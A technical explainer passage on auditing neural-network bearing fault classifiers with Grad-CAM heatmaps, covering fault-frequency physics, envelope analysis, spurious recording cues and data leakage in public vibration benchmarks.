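# Using Grad-CAM heatmaps to check whether a fault classifier relies on physical fault signatures or on spurious correlations

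## Fault signatures, spurious cues and the question put to a heatmap

A fault classifier is a program that sorts recordings from a machine into classes such as "healthy" or "inner-ring fault". Most recordings are of vibration, but some are of sound or electric current. The program is often a neural network trained on labelled examples. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a heatmap, a coloured map that scores each part of the input by its importance to one of the network's decisions. Engineers use it to judge whether the network responds to damage or to something else that happens to differ between the recordings.

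Users of a fault classifier need to check what it relies on because accuracy alone does not show this. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* that a fault model can score highly while its users have no good way of knowing whether it has learned relevant features. Training favours any feature that separates the classes. If a laboratory recorded all its healthy bearings with one sensor and all its damaged ones with another, a network could reach a perfect test score by telling the sensors apart, but it would fail on machines where that difference was missing.

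Most of the research concerns rolling bearings, which fail often. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that bearing defects account for 40–50% of electric motor failures. Bearings also suit this kind of audit because an engineer can use simple geometry to predict how damage should affect the vibration signal, then compare the heatmap with that prediction.

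### How a damaged bearing makes a signal

A bearing lets a shaft turn inside a fixed housing. Usually, the inner ring turns with the shaft and the outer ring stays still in the housing, while balls or rollers run between them in a cage that keeps them evenly spaced. If a flake of steel breaks away from the track on the outer ring, it leaves a pit, and every ball that rolls over the pit strikes its edge. Each brief impact makes the surrounding structure vibrate at its natural frequencies. The vibration dies away, and then the next ball strikes. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023), a paper on explaining bearing classifiers, traces this impact model to work from 1984.

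The pitch of the ringing depends on the structure. A rig resonance is a band of frequencies that a particular machine, mounting and sensor amplify, whatever excites them, and the band varies between set-ups. *The Effect of Defect Size and Location in Roller Bearing Fault Detection* (2025) places it at 2–4 kHz on one test rig, while *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) works with a band from 300 to 2,000 Hz for another. Brüel & Kjær's note *Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics* explains that, at constant speed, the rate of the blows, called the fault frequency, depends only on the bearing's geometry. Engineers write BPFO (ball-pass frequency, outer race) for a defect on the outer ring and BPFI for one on the inner.

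The formulas follow from the way a ball rolls. Let the shaft turn f times a second, let the bearing have n balls of diameter d, and let their centres run on a circle of diameter D, the pitch diameter. The contact angle α measures how far the line through a ball's two contact points tilts away from the radial direction; in a bearing that carries only a sideways load it is about zero. Each ball touches the still outer ring on one side and the moving inner ring on the other, so its centre travels at half the speed of the inner track. The inner track has a diameter of D − d·cos α at the contact, which means that the set of balls circles the bearing (f/2)·(1 − (d/D)·cos α) times a second. All n balls pass a fixed pit on the outer ring in each circuit, and hence

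BPFO = (n·f/2) · (1 − (d/D)·cos α)

The inner ring turns faster than the balls. A pit on it meets them at the difference between the two speeds, which gives

BPFI = (n·f/2) · (1 + (d/D)·cos α)

*Signal Processing for the Condition-Based Maintenance of Rotating Machines via Vibration Analysis* (Matania, Bachar and colleagues, 2024) lists both formulas, along with those for cage and ball defects.

The 6205 bearing is a useful example because the most heavily used public recordings, from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), come from a motor with an SKF 6205 at its drive end. NSK's *6205 Series* data sheet lists nine balls of 7.938 mm, and the pitch diameter is about 39 mm, so d/D is 0.203. At 30 turns a second and a contact angle of zero, n·f/2 is 135. BPFO is then 135 × 0.797, or about 107.5 Hz, and BPFI is 135 × 1.203, or about 162.5 Hz. A ball therefore strikes a pit on the outer ring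 every 9.3 milliseconds, and a pit on the inner ring every 6.2 milliseconds. These frequencies match the multiples of shaft speed that Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues quote for the CWRU bearing, 3.5848 and 5.4152.

The two frequencies always add up to n·f, so their sum can be used to check published figures. MathWorks' *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, a worked example on data from a different test rig, gives a shaft speed of 25 Hz, a BPFO of 81.125 Hz and a BPFI of 118.875 Hz. The BPFO and BPFI add up to 200 Hz, eight times the shaft speed, which is consistent with a bearing that has eight balls.

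Fault frequencies in real machines differ slightly from the formulas because balls slide as well as roll, and *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* accepts deviations of up to 2%. Changes in speed have a larger effect. The CWRU motor slowed from about 1,797 to 1,721 revolutions a minute as its load rose, which lowers BPFO from 107.4 to 102.8 Hz.

### From vibration to spectrum, envelope and spectrogram

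A spectrum shows how much energy a signal has at each frequency. One might expect the spectrum of an outer-ring fault to have a peak at 107.5 Hz, and usually it has no clear one. The energy is in the ringing, at several thousand hertz, and the fault frequency governs only how the ringing swells and fades. A simplified signal makes the point. Let a tone of 3,000 Hz swell and fade 107.5 times a second, by a fraction m smaller than one:

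x(t) = (1 + m·cos(2π·107.5·t)) · cos(2π·3000·t)

Multiplied out, this is a sum of three steady tones, at 2,892.5, 3,000 and 3,107.5 Hz. There is nothing at 107.5.

Envelope analysis recovers the missing frequency. *Improved Order Tracking in Vibration Data Utilizing Variable Frequency Drive Signature* (2025) describes it in three steps. The engineer filters the signal to a band where resonance amplifies the blows, uses the Hilbert transform to trace the filtered signal's outline (its envelope), and computes the spectrum of that envelope. For the simplified signal, the envelope is 1 + m·cos(2π·107.5·t), and its spectrum has a single peak at 107.5 Hz, apart from the constant level. Real blows are sharper than a cosine, so a real envelope spectrum also has peaks at whole-number multiples of the fault frequency.

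In MathWorks' example with measured data, the raw spectrum of an inner-ring fault has no clear pattern at BPFI, while most of the energy in the envelope spectrum lies at BPFI and its multiples. For an outer-ring fault from the same rig, noise hides the peaks even in the envelope spectrum until the signal passes through a filter centred on 2.67 kHz. Using the CWRU data, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues gave a simple classifier only three numbers per recording segment, the energies at the outer-ring, inner-ring and ball fault frequencies. It reached 67.76% accuracy with energies from the raw spectrum and 97.47% with energies from the envelope spectrum of segments of the same length.

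Many neural networks receive a spectrogram instead. A program makes one by cutting the signal into short overlapping windows, computing a spectrum for each and placing the spectra side by side. The horizontal axis shows time, the vertical axis shows frequency and colour shows energy. A resonance appears as a horizontal band. If the windows are short enough, the separate blows appear as vertical streaks across it.

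### The classifier and its heatmap

A convolutional network treats such a picture much as it would treat a photograph. It slides small filters, each a little grid of numbers, over the input. A filter gives a high value wherever the patch beneath it resembles the filter's pattern, and the resulting array, with one value per position, is called a feature map. Further layers slide filters over the feature maps of earlier layers and shrink them, and a last layer turns the result into one score per class. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters until the scores agree with the labels. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, by Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues, describes two networks built at the bearing maker SKF in 2021. The smaller one has 69,644 adjustable numbers and sorts spectrograms of 112 by 112 points into twelve classes. A network of this kind receives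 only the pictures and their labels, not the bearing's dimensions or the formulas for BPFO and BPFI.

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for one input and one class. It weights each feature map of a chosen convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, then adds the weighted maps together. The heatmap is warm where the sum is high. Engineers resize it to fit the input, such as a spectrogram or envelope spectrum, and lay it on top. The heatmap marks regions of the input but doesn't show which property of a region mattered.

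### Three kinds of cue

A fault classifier can rely on portable signatures, rig-bound effects or recording cues. Rig-bound effects are real consequences of the damage but exist only on one rig, so the common division into physical fault signatures and spurious correlations is too coarse for machines.

A portable signature is a pattern that the fault causes on any machine with such a bearing. The standard example is the repetition of blows at the fault frequency. Matania and colleagues remark that the frequency of the vibration is what counts for diagnosing a bearing and that its exact shape matters little. The vibration's strength is also less dependable than its frequency. According to Case Western Reserve University's description of its test rig, *Apparatus & Procedures*, the position of an outer-ring fault relative to the loaded part of the bearing directly affects the vibration response,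 so the experimenters placed faults at three, six and twelve o'clock. The blows come at the same rate in all three positions.

The rule carries over to other bearings and speeds, but a network may have learned only one instance of it. A network that responds to a peak at 107 Hz has learned a true fault signature, but only for the CWRU bearing at one speed. On the rig in the MathWorks example, the same kind of damage produces a peak at 81 Hz. Lu, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis*, correct for speed by expressing the frequency axis in multiples of shaft speed, but the differences between bearings remain.

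Rig-bound effects are changes that the fault causes, but in a form specific to one machine, mounting and sensor. For example, a damaged bearing may shift a resonance or make it louder. Liefstingh and colleagues concluded in 2021 that their networks had learned mainly the resonances of the test set-up. They added that a defect can alter those resonances, which might explain why the networks did so well, but that what the networks had learned would not help on other machines.

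Recording cues come from how and when the recordings were made. They include the sensor's position, the load on the motor, the day of the session and the 50 or 60 Hz hum from mains electricity. These cues are spurious because they correlate with the label in the data but the fault does not cause them. A network that relies on a spurious cue has learned a shortcut. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues describe an example in the CWRU files, where the healthy recordings have 48,000 samples per second and the faulty recordings they used have 12,000. Cutting both into pieces of 1,024 samples produces healthy pieces that last 21 milliseconds and faulty pieces that last 85, and a network can separate the two by that difference alone.

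Even careful data collection would not remove every spurious cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes correlations created by careless or partial sampling from correlations that exist in the world. The sampling rates are an example of the first kind. Load can be an example of the second, because heavy loads wear bearings out, so the heavily loaded machines in a working factory's records will tend to be the faulty ones.

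### Why rig-bound effects make verdicts disputable

In an invented example, a pump rings at 3.0 kHz when its bearing is sound. Damage to the inner ring loosens the fit slightly and lowers the frequency to 2.8 kHz. A network trained on this pump labels it correctly every time, and the heatmap shows a warm horizontal stripe at 2.8 kHz.

One engineer approves because the damage produced the shift, the network detects it, and the alarm goes off when it should. Another objects that the next pump has a different housing and rings at 2.3 kHz whatever the state of its bearing, and that a loose mounting bolt on the first pump could also lower the resonance and set off the alarm. Although they agree on every fact about the network, they disagree about what it is for.

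Whether the stripe at 2.8 kHz is spurious depends on the definition. If "spurious" means that the fault does not cause the feature, the stripe is legitimate. Steinmann and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the intended task, so the answer changes with the task. In their example, a classifier sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The background is spurious if the aim is to recognise the bird, but relevant if the aim is to recognise the habitat. Similarly, the shifted resonance is useful evidence for a monitor that will only ever serve this one pump, at least while nobody disturbs the mounting, but it is a liability in a product meant for all pumps. Anyone reporting a verdict therefore has to state which machines it covers, because otherwise two competent people can read the same heatmap and report opposite results.

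To record a damaged bearing, a laboratory normally takes the rig apart and mounts a different bearing, and the reassembly can also change the resonance. Liefstingh and colleagues cite a 2015 benchmark study by Smith and Randall as showing that in the CWRU data the assembly of the rig affects the vibration more than the defect does. A stripe at 2.8 kHz might therefore reflect the damage or only how tight the bolts were that day, and in the second case it is a recording cue. One could test this by mounting the same healthy bearing several times and measuring how much the resonance shifts. The portable signature can appear in the same place, since the impacts repeat inside the resonance band, and *CS-SHAP* (2025), a paper on another attribution method, notes that different fault components can share similar carrier frequencies. All three kinds of cue can therefore produce a stripe at the same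 height in the picture.

### Plausible and faithful heatmaps

A heatmap is plausible if it looks right to an expert, and faithful if it marks what the model's output depends on. An engineer with some knowledge of bearings can judge plausibility from the map alone, but testing faithfulness requires running the model on changed inputs to see whether the scores move as expected from the map.

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* measures how well a model agrees with expert reasoning. Its method assigns an importance score to each frequency of the envelope spectrum and calculates the share of total importance at BPFO and its first ten harmonics. A high share means that the scores are concentrated at the frequencies an engineer would check, but it does not show whether they describe the network correctly. The paper's experiments compare four attribution methods.

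A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful to the classifier, or the reverse. It might highlight the resonance band, as textbooks would lead an engineer to expect, while the decision actually depends on mains hum. This is the more dangerous case, because an engineer has little reason to investigate a heatmap that looks right. In the reverse case, the heatmap highlights 60 Hz because the network does respond to the hum. An engineer in a hurry may mistake this for a failure of the method and discard the map as noise, although it is one of the most useful findings an audit could produce.

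### Two claims an audit might make

Showing that a model uses the fault signature requires quite different evidence from showing that it uses no spurious cue.

The claim that a model uses the fault signature is an existence claim, so one good demonstration is enough to establish it for the inputs tested. If an engineer changes only the rate of the impacts and the score for "outer-ring fault" drops, the score depended on that rate. Changing only the rate is hard in practice, but the engineer knows from the physics of the fault which feature to change.

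Showing that a network uses the fault signature does not show that it ignores spurious cues. For example, a network might give a recording three points for peaks at the fault frequency and two for mains hum, and report a fault at two points or more. If every faulty recording in the laboratory data has both, each scores five. Removing the peaks lowers the score to two, so the network does use the signature. But it will also report a fault on every healthy machine with a noisy power supply, because hum alone scores two points.

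To show that a model uses no spurious cue, an auditor has to rule out every possible one. No formula lists them, so the auditor has to rely on knowledge of how the data were made, and people overlook things. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues found that an earlier version of their own work had treated two sets of CWRU files as ball faults and inner-ring faults, when both sets held the same inner-ring fault at two sampling rates. The mistake had survived several rounds of corrections. Any model that separated those two classes must have used something other than the type of fault.

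Even for a cue on the list, a negative result only puts an upper limit on the share of decisions that depend on it. If removing the hum changes none of 300 decisions, the true share could still be about 1%, since the upper 95% bound after no events in N independent trials is roughly 3/N. Segments cut from one long recording are far from independent, so 300 of them may give only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

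A cold region in a heatmap is evidence that the network ignored that region only if the map would have been warm had the network used it, and this needs to be tested before anyone relies on it. Some spurious cues also occupy the same region as the fault signature. For example, if the damaged bearings were recorded with a higher amplifier setting, the cue is loudness, which appears in the same part of a spectrogram as the ringing.

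## Listing the spurious cues in the data before reading a heatmap

A network can learn a spurious cue only if the cue is in its training data, so an auditor can look for cues before computing any heatmaps. This order matters because researchers who planted known cues in training data found that heatmaps help mainly when the viewer already suspects the cue. The auditor starts by checking in the recording history which bearings, sensors, loads, speeds, days and files go with each label.

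### Cross-tabulating the recording history

The auditor makes a table with one row per recording and one column per known circumstance. Amplifier gain, sampling rate and bearing manufacturer belong in it, and so do properties of the file itself, such as its length and the average value of the signal. For each column, the auditor works out how well that column alone predicts the label. The best rule picks the commonest label for each value. If n(v, y) recordings have value v and label y, and there are N recordings in all, the rule's accuracy is

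accuracy = (1/N) · Σ_v max_y n(v, y)

Suppose a laboratory has eight recordings of four bearings:

| Recording | Label | Bearing | Day | Sensor | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | A | Monday | X | low |
| 2 | healthy | A | Monday | X | high |
| 3 | healthy | B | Monday | X | low |
| 4 | healthy | B | Monday | Y | high |
| 5 | faulty | C | Tuesday | Y | low |
| 6 | faulty | C | Tuesday | Y | high |
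| 7 | faulty | D | Tuesday | X | low |
| 8 | faulty | D | Tuesday | Y | high |

Load predicts the label with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, because each load occurs twice with each label. The sensor predicts six of the eight labels correctly (75%), and the day predicts all eight. The bearing also predicts all eight, because each bearing has only one label.

A cue with a perfect count is a concern only if the same values appear again in the test data. File names predict every label in the table, but they are useless on new files. Suppose the laboratory trains on bearings A and C and tests on B and D. Recognising individual bearings no longer helps. The sensor rule from A and C (X means healthy, Y means faulty) gets two of the four test recordings right, which is chance, but the day rule still gets all four. A network might recognise Tuesday by a cable that someone moved overnight,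 and no choice of test bearings from this table would reveal that.

Pairs of columns need the same count. If the healthy recordings came from sensor X at low load and sensor Y at high load, and the faulty ones came from sensor X at high load and sensor Y at low load, neither column would predict anything alone, but together they would predict every label.

Sampling rate is a possible spurious cue in the CWRU files because it differs between the healthy and faulty recordings, as Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues described. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) removes this mismatch by resampling the healthy recordings to 12,000 samples per second. But then only the healthy class has passed through resampling software, which filters out everything above the new limit of 6 kHz. If this filter differs from the one in the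 original recorder, the healthy class will have a slightly different level just below 6 kHz. An auditor can check for this by comparing the average spectra of the classes near that frequency. *When Labels Are Scarce* (Mallick and Choi, 2026) avoids the mismatch by using recordings at 48,000 samples per second for every class.

### Many recordings, few bearings

The CWRU experimenters used electric sparks to erode pits 7 to 28 thousandths of an inch in diameter in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. They mounted bearings at both ends of a motor, ran each assembly at four loads and recorded about ten seconds at a time. Rosa and colleagues point out that each faulty bearing was run at all four loads, and that every healthy recording comes from a single pair of bearings. The healthy label therefore also identifies that pair, and any split of the healthy recordings puts the same pair in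 both the training and test sets.

To fix this, they train the network to classify inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults separately, each as present or absent. Recordings of the other faults can then serve as negative examples for each fault, so all the healthy recordings can be kept for testing.

Paderborn University's 2016 dataset contains six healthy bearings, twelve with artificial damage and fourteen that developed faults in accelerated lifetime tests, according to *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025). The university recorded each bearing 20 times under each of four combinations of speed, torque and radial force. Vieira and colleagues used the healthy bearings and those with a single naturally developed fault, which gave them 1,360 recordings but only 17 bearings, five of them with outer-ring damage. A network could therefore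 label every recording correctly by memorising the 17 bearings.

The way the engineer divides the data determines whether a test reveals such memorising. Engineers usually cut the recordings into short segments, shuffle them and set aside a fifth for testing. This causes data leakage, in which training and test data share information that will be absent in use. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues found the problem in an earlier version of their own program, which cut segments of 1,024 samples with 50% overlap before shuffling. Each segment except the first and last in a recording shares half its samples with the segment before it and half with the one after. With an 80/20 split, such a segment in the test set has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of these neighbours in the training set.

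Even when segments don't overlap, segments from the same recording can end up in both the training and test sets. Keeping each recording whole prevents this, but the Paderborn dataset contains twenty repeat recordings of each bearing at the same speed and load, of which fifteen may go into the training set and five into the test set. Splitting by load or speed still puts the same bearings in both sets. Only a bearing-wise split, which keeps all data from one physical bearing in the same set, prevents the network from recognising a test bearing from its training data.

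### How common the problem is in published work

The most often quoted figure is that 40 of 41 studies on CWRU data used a design vulnerable to this kind of leakage. Vieira and colleagues take it from earlier work, chiefly a 2021 survey by Rauber and colleagues, and date the reviewed studies to 2008–2020. Loca, who co-wrote that survey, concludes less precisely in a dissertation that most research on the CWRU data uses similar patterns for training and testing. The count covers only the studies' design and doesn't measure how much each score would fall under a better one.

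In *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024) surveyed 55 earlier works that used the Paderborn data. They found that leakage was likely in ten and that only six handled the problem properly, which leaves 39 in neither group. Vieira and colleagues summarise the two surveys as reporting splitting problems in over 90% of papers, which seems to count the 39 as faulty. The Paderborn survey shows only that good practice was rare and that leakage was likely in about one paper in five.

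Vieira and colleagues then examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not describe its split, so none reported a bearing-wise split. Seventeen of the 18 reported results of 97% or more. The sample is small, and the researchers picked only ten of the papers at random, but it shows no sign that the surveys had changed common practice.

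### The same network on familiar and unfamiliar bearings

Rosa and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 95% to 53% when Hendriks and colleagues split the CWRU data by fault size instead of load. In that dataset, splitting by fault size also puts different faulty bearings in the training and test sets. But holding bearings back for testing leaves fewer for training, and the network may do worse for that reason alone.

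Vieira and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training a convolutional network once and changing only the test. The network had about 172,000 parameters and took either the raw waveform or its spectrum as input. Besides CWRU and Paderborn, they used UORED, a University of Ottawa dataset of 20 bearings. They measured AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen example with a given fault above one without it, averaged over the fault types. Guessing gives 50%.

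| Dataset and input | Unseen bearings | Training bearings in another condition | Held-back parts of training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, waveform | 66.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| CWRU, spectrum | 62.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Paderborn, waveform | 53.2% | 85.9% | 98.2% |
| Paderborn, spectrum | 53.3% | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| UORED, waveform | 91.8% | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| UORED, spectrum | 74.8% | 81.2% | 90.1% |

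On the Paderborn data, a network that scored 100% on unused parts of its training recordings did little better than guessing on new bearings. The middle column matters most for current practice, because nine of the 18 papers from 2025 split their data by condition. On CWRU, splitting by condition inflated the score as much as mixing segments did.

The effect is smaller on UORED, for two likely reasons. The Ottawa experimenters recorded every bearing when it was healthy and then at two stages of damage, so recognising a bearing does not reveal whether it is faulty. Also, only some of the UORED test recordings in the middle column came from training bearings. On CWRU, the drop probably overstates the effect of memorising bearings, because each unseen bearing also has a fault size that was absent from the training data.

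A simulation in the same paper shows that leakage can raise a score above what is possible on new bearings. Each simulated sample has three fault features, which average 0 for healthy bearings and 1.5 for faulty ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. It also has 48 identity features, each of which is high for only one bearing. The best method that ignores bearing identity averages the three fault features and compares the result with 0.75. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, so this method is right with probability Φ(0.75·√3) ≈ 90.3%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two standard classifiers scored above this limit when the test samples came from training bearings. Leakage also reversed their ranking. Logistic regression scored higher on the training bearings, but a decision tree scored higher on new ones once training included at least four bearings.

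When Vieira and colleagues raised the share of UORED bearings used for training from one in five to four in five, keeping the number of training samples about the same, the score on unseen bearings rose. It also rose steadily on Paderborn. This may be because a fault signature is useful for every bearing in the training set while a memorised identity is useful for only one, so memorising becomes less useful as bearings are added. In the simulation, the advantage of testing on bearings already seen in training also shrank as bearings were added. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, this favours buying more bearings over recording the same ones for longer.

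The choice of input also mattered. With tuned settings, the network scored 80.2% on unseen Paderborn bearings when given envelope spectra and 59.5% when given waveforms. On CWRU, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) scored 84.4% using measures such as the peak heights at the fault frequencies, while the best network scored 74.5%. Envelope spectra did not help on UORED, where the plain spectrum did best.

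However, the original Paderborn study reported 98.3% accuracy with a bearing-wise split, and at least two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. A low score from one network therefore does not prove that the Paderborn bearings lack a common, learnable signature.

### Benchmarks that fix the split in advance

*Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, a 2026 conference paper by Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, defines each split by a query on the recording history, so anyone can repeat it exactly. One query might select CWRU recordings at 1,797, 1,772 and 1,750 rpm for training and those at 1,730 rpm for testing. The program cuts recordings into segments only after the split and fits any scaling on the training data alone.

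"Leakage-safe" here means that the training and test sets come from different recordings, but not necessarily from different bearings. Two of the six scenarios change only the operating condition (CWRU load and Paderborn running conditions), so the same bearings appear in both sets. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues' corrected program holds out whole operating conditions, so it has the same limit wherever one bearing ran under several conditions. Knap and colleagues include a Paderborn scenario with unseen bearings, but it holds out only one bearing per class, so the test set contains four independent examples, however many segments the program cuts from them.

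Mallick and Choi state which unit they held out for each of six bearing datasets. On unseen Paderborn bearings, their model averaged a macro-F1 of 48.9% over three classes. Macro-F1 is the average across classes of the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The model had only about one second of labelled signal per class, so the low score has more than one possible cause. On another Ottawa dataset, they held out speed profiles and reached 99.4%, but they warn that this does not establish transfer to an independent machine.

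Reporting results on two splits side by side makes leakage measurable. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) proposes this as a standard audit, after finding that the choice of split alone changed accuracy by more than 70 percentage points with the same data and model. That result comes from one run-to-failure dataset. *UniqueShip* (2026) found a similar gap when classifying ships by underwater sound. F1 fell by 13–14 points on one dataset and 61 on another once no ship was in both the training and test sets. Changing the split also changes the training set, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

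### Training on input without fault information

A recording history leaves out any spurious cue that nobody wrote down. To find such cues, an auditor can remove everything the fault could have caused from the data and train a classifier on what remains. If the classifier still predicts the label, the remaining data contains a spurious cue.

In the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing a picture, background noise probably differs between the two groups and lets a model identify the patients without using their speech. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) cut out the silent stretches, joined them together and trained a speech model on those alone. It identified the patients with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the original recordings.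 On silences from a Mandarin collection, the same method reached 57.3%, close to guessing. After the researchers removed steady noise from the Pitt recordings and evened out their volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on silence and 82% on full recordings.

The silence test shows that a cue is available, but not that a model trained on full recordings uses it. Liu and colleagues came closer to showing that when they trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech from the same sessions. The model still "detected" the participant's disease 83.1% of the time. Interviewers may speak differently to patients, but they could have done so in the Mandarin recordings too, where the figure was 64.1%.

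Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one corpus, though its extent varies. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) ran similar tests on five collections of clinical speech. With one type of input feature, classifiers given only silence scored at least as well as those given full recordings on three of the collections. For speech disorders in the TORGO collection, for example, the F1 score was 0.90 from silence and 0.87 from full audio. On the two collections of Parkinson's patients, silence gave worse results. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them includes about three people. Jouaiti and Ma add that their tests neither identify the cues nor show that they account for all the performance.

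A few seconds recorded before the motor starts are the nearest equivalent to silence, since impacts and their ringing fill the recording once the machine runs. The bearing is not turning, so it cannot produce impacts, but the sensor, cable, amplifier and room are the same. A classifier that separates "healthy" from "faulty" on those seconds is using a recording cue. If it cannot separate them, it may still rely on cues that exist only while the machine runs, such as a difference in load, or on a difference in amplifier gain that the stationary signal is too weak to reveal.

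### Why a recording's fingerprint leaves no bright spot

Some cues would appear at a predictable location in a heatmap. Mains hum would make a thin stripe at 50 or 60 Hz, and a trace of resampling in the CWRU data would appear just under 6 kHz. The auditor should note these locations next to the cues on the list.

The mark left by a particular assembly is different. On its way to the recorder, the vibration passes through the housing, mounting, sensor and amplifier, which together multiply each frequency f by a factor H(f). On a logarithmic scale, which many spectrograms use, the multiplication becomes an addition:

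log |X(t, f)| ≈ log |S(t, f)| + log |H(f)|

Here S is the vibration at its source and X is what the recorder stores. H does not depend on time, so it adds the same profile to every column of the picture, across all frequencies. This profile identifies the recording. It includes the resonances of the test set-up, which the SKF researchers concluded their CWRU networks had mainly learned, and many small differences at other frequencies.

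A classifier can tell two assemblies apart from small differences in level if it combines many frequencies. Suppose the assemblies differ at each of 400 frequencies by a fifth of the standard deviation of the random scatter between measurements, and the scatter is independent across frequencies. A classifier that uses one frequency, with its threshold halfway between the two levels, is wrong with probability Φ(−0.1), or 46% of the time. If it adds up all 400, the difference grows 400-fold and the scatter only 20-fold, so the separation rises from 0.2 to 4 standard deviations and the error falls to Φ(−2), about 2.3%.

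A faithful heatmap of that classifier would be the same mid-scale colour throughout, because no single region matters much. An engineer could easily mistake it for a failed computation. If the software stretches the colours to fill the scale, slight variations may show up as blobs, and one of them may happen to lie on the resonance band.

Jouaiti and Ma's experiments show how such a cue can spread through time and across features. Removing the first second of each recording did not change performance, and models trained on only the first second did about as well on full recordings as models trained on all of the audio. When they applied an attribution method to TORGO, loudness was the most important feature. After they equalised the loudness of the recordings, the score on full audio stayed about the same (0.83, compared with 0.82 before) and other features became the most important. The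 score on silence was still 0.92, so an auditor who had trusted the first attribution and corrected the loudness would not have fixed the problem.

### What a score on unseen bearings settles

A high score on unseen bearings rules out the explanation that the network succeeded by recognising individual bearings. It also estimates how well the network will do on other bearings from the same rig, recorded in the same way. This estimate can be rough. In Vieira and colleagues' best Paderborn result, the standard deviation over 100 different splits was 14.5 percentage points, so the score depended heavily on which few bearings were in the test set.

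A cue that every bearing on the rig shares does not show up in the score, because a network can use it on a new bearing as easily as on an old one. Vieira and colleagues give the example of interference present in all the faulty recordings and none of the healthy ones. Mallick and Choi name candidate cues in UORED, where manufacturer and load are correlated with the type of fault, and recording conditions with the stage of damage. They subtract the mean from each segment, which removes a constant offset but leaves the effects of manufacturer and amplifier gain. A bearing-wise split also fails to expose reliance on rig resonances if damage shifts them in the same way each time.

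The dependable way to deal with a shared cue is to break its link with the label. In the eight-recording example, the laboratory could record a healthy bearing on Tuesday and a faulty one on Monday, then test the trained network on both. If the predictions follow the day rather than the bearing's condition, the network has learned the day. Where nobody can make new recordings, as with the public datasets, the cue has to stay on the list until someone can alter it in the signal.

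## Checking that the input and the heatmap can show the fault signature

A heatmap can mark only what has a location in the network's input. If the input blurs repeated impacts together, no heatmap will show them repeating, whatever the network has learned. Before training anything, an auditor can use the sampling rate, the window length and the network's layer sizes to calculate whether a heatmap could show the repetition.

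### Where the signature appears in four kinds of input

The table shows where an outer-ring fault in the CWRU bearing and a fixed rig resonance at 3,000 Hz would each appear at 30 turns a second. An order map plots energy against frequency divided by shaft speed, so a component at order 2 repeats twice per turn.

| Input | What it keeps | What it hides | Fault signature | Fixed resonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
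| Raw waveform | Everything the sensor recorded | Nothing, but its only axis is time | Bursts every 9.3 ms | The oscillation inside each burst |
| Spectrogram | Energy by time and frequency | Changes much faster than a window | Streaks 9.3 ms apart, if windows are short | Horizontal band at 3,000 Hz |
| Envelope spectrum | Rates at which the vibration swells and fades | The frequency of the ringing | Peaks at 107.5 Hz and its multiples | No position of its own |
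| Order map | Energy per turn of the shaft | Frequencies in hertz, unless the speed is known | Lines at multiples of 3.585, at every speed | Order 100 at 30 turns a second, order 120 at 25 |

The raw waveform must contain the strike rate, since envelope analysis computes the rate from it. But the blows and the ringing happen at the same moments, so you can't tell from a warm patch on the time axis which of them mattered. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict the fault frequency along with the fault class. From segments of 1,024 raw samples, its average error was about 6 Hz. This is limited evidence that the network measured the rate, because at a fixed speed each class has only one fault frequency, and a network that recognised the class by any cue could output the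 right frequency.

The envelope spectrum shows the strike rate separately but discards the frequency of the ringing. *CS-SHAP* gives the example of a CWRU recording in which an outer-ring fault excites ringing at both 2.87 and 3.4 kHz. Attribution on the envelope spectrum marked BPFO as important but could not show which ringing carried it. The ordinary spectrum keeps the ringing frequency but can fail to separate faults that ring at similar frequencies. An inner-ring component and a ball-fault component both lie near 3.3 kHz, and attribution on the ordinary spectrum gave that region both positive and negative importance. For ball faults, even the envelope spectrum may be a poor choice, because *Attention-embedded Quadratic Network (Qttention) for Effective and Interpretable Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2022) reports that their characteristic frequency is hard to find in the CWRU recordings.

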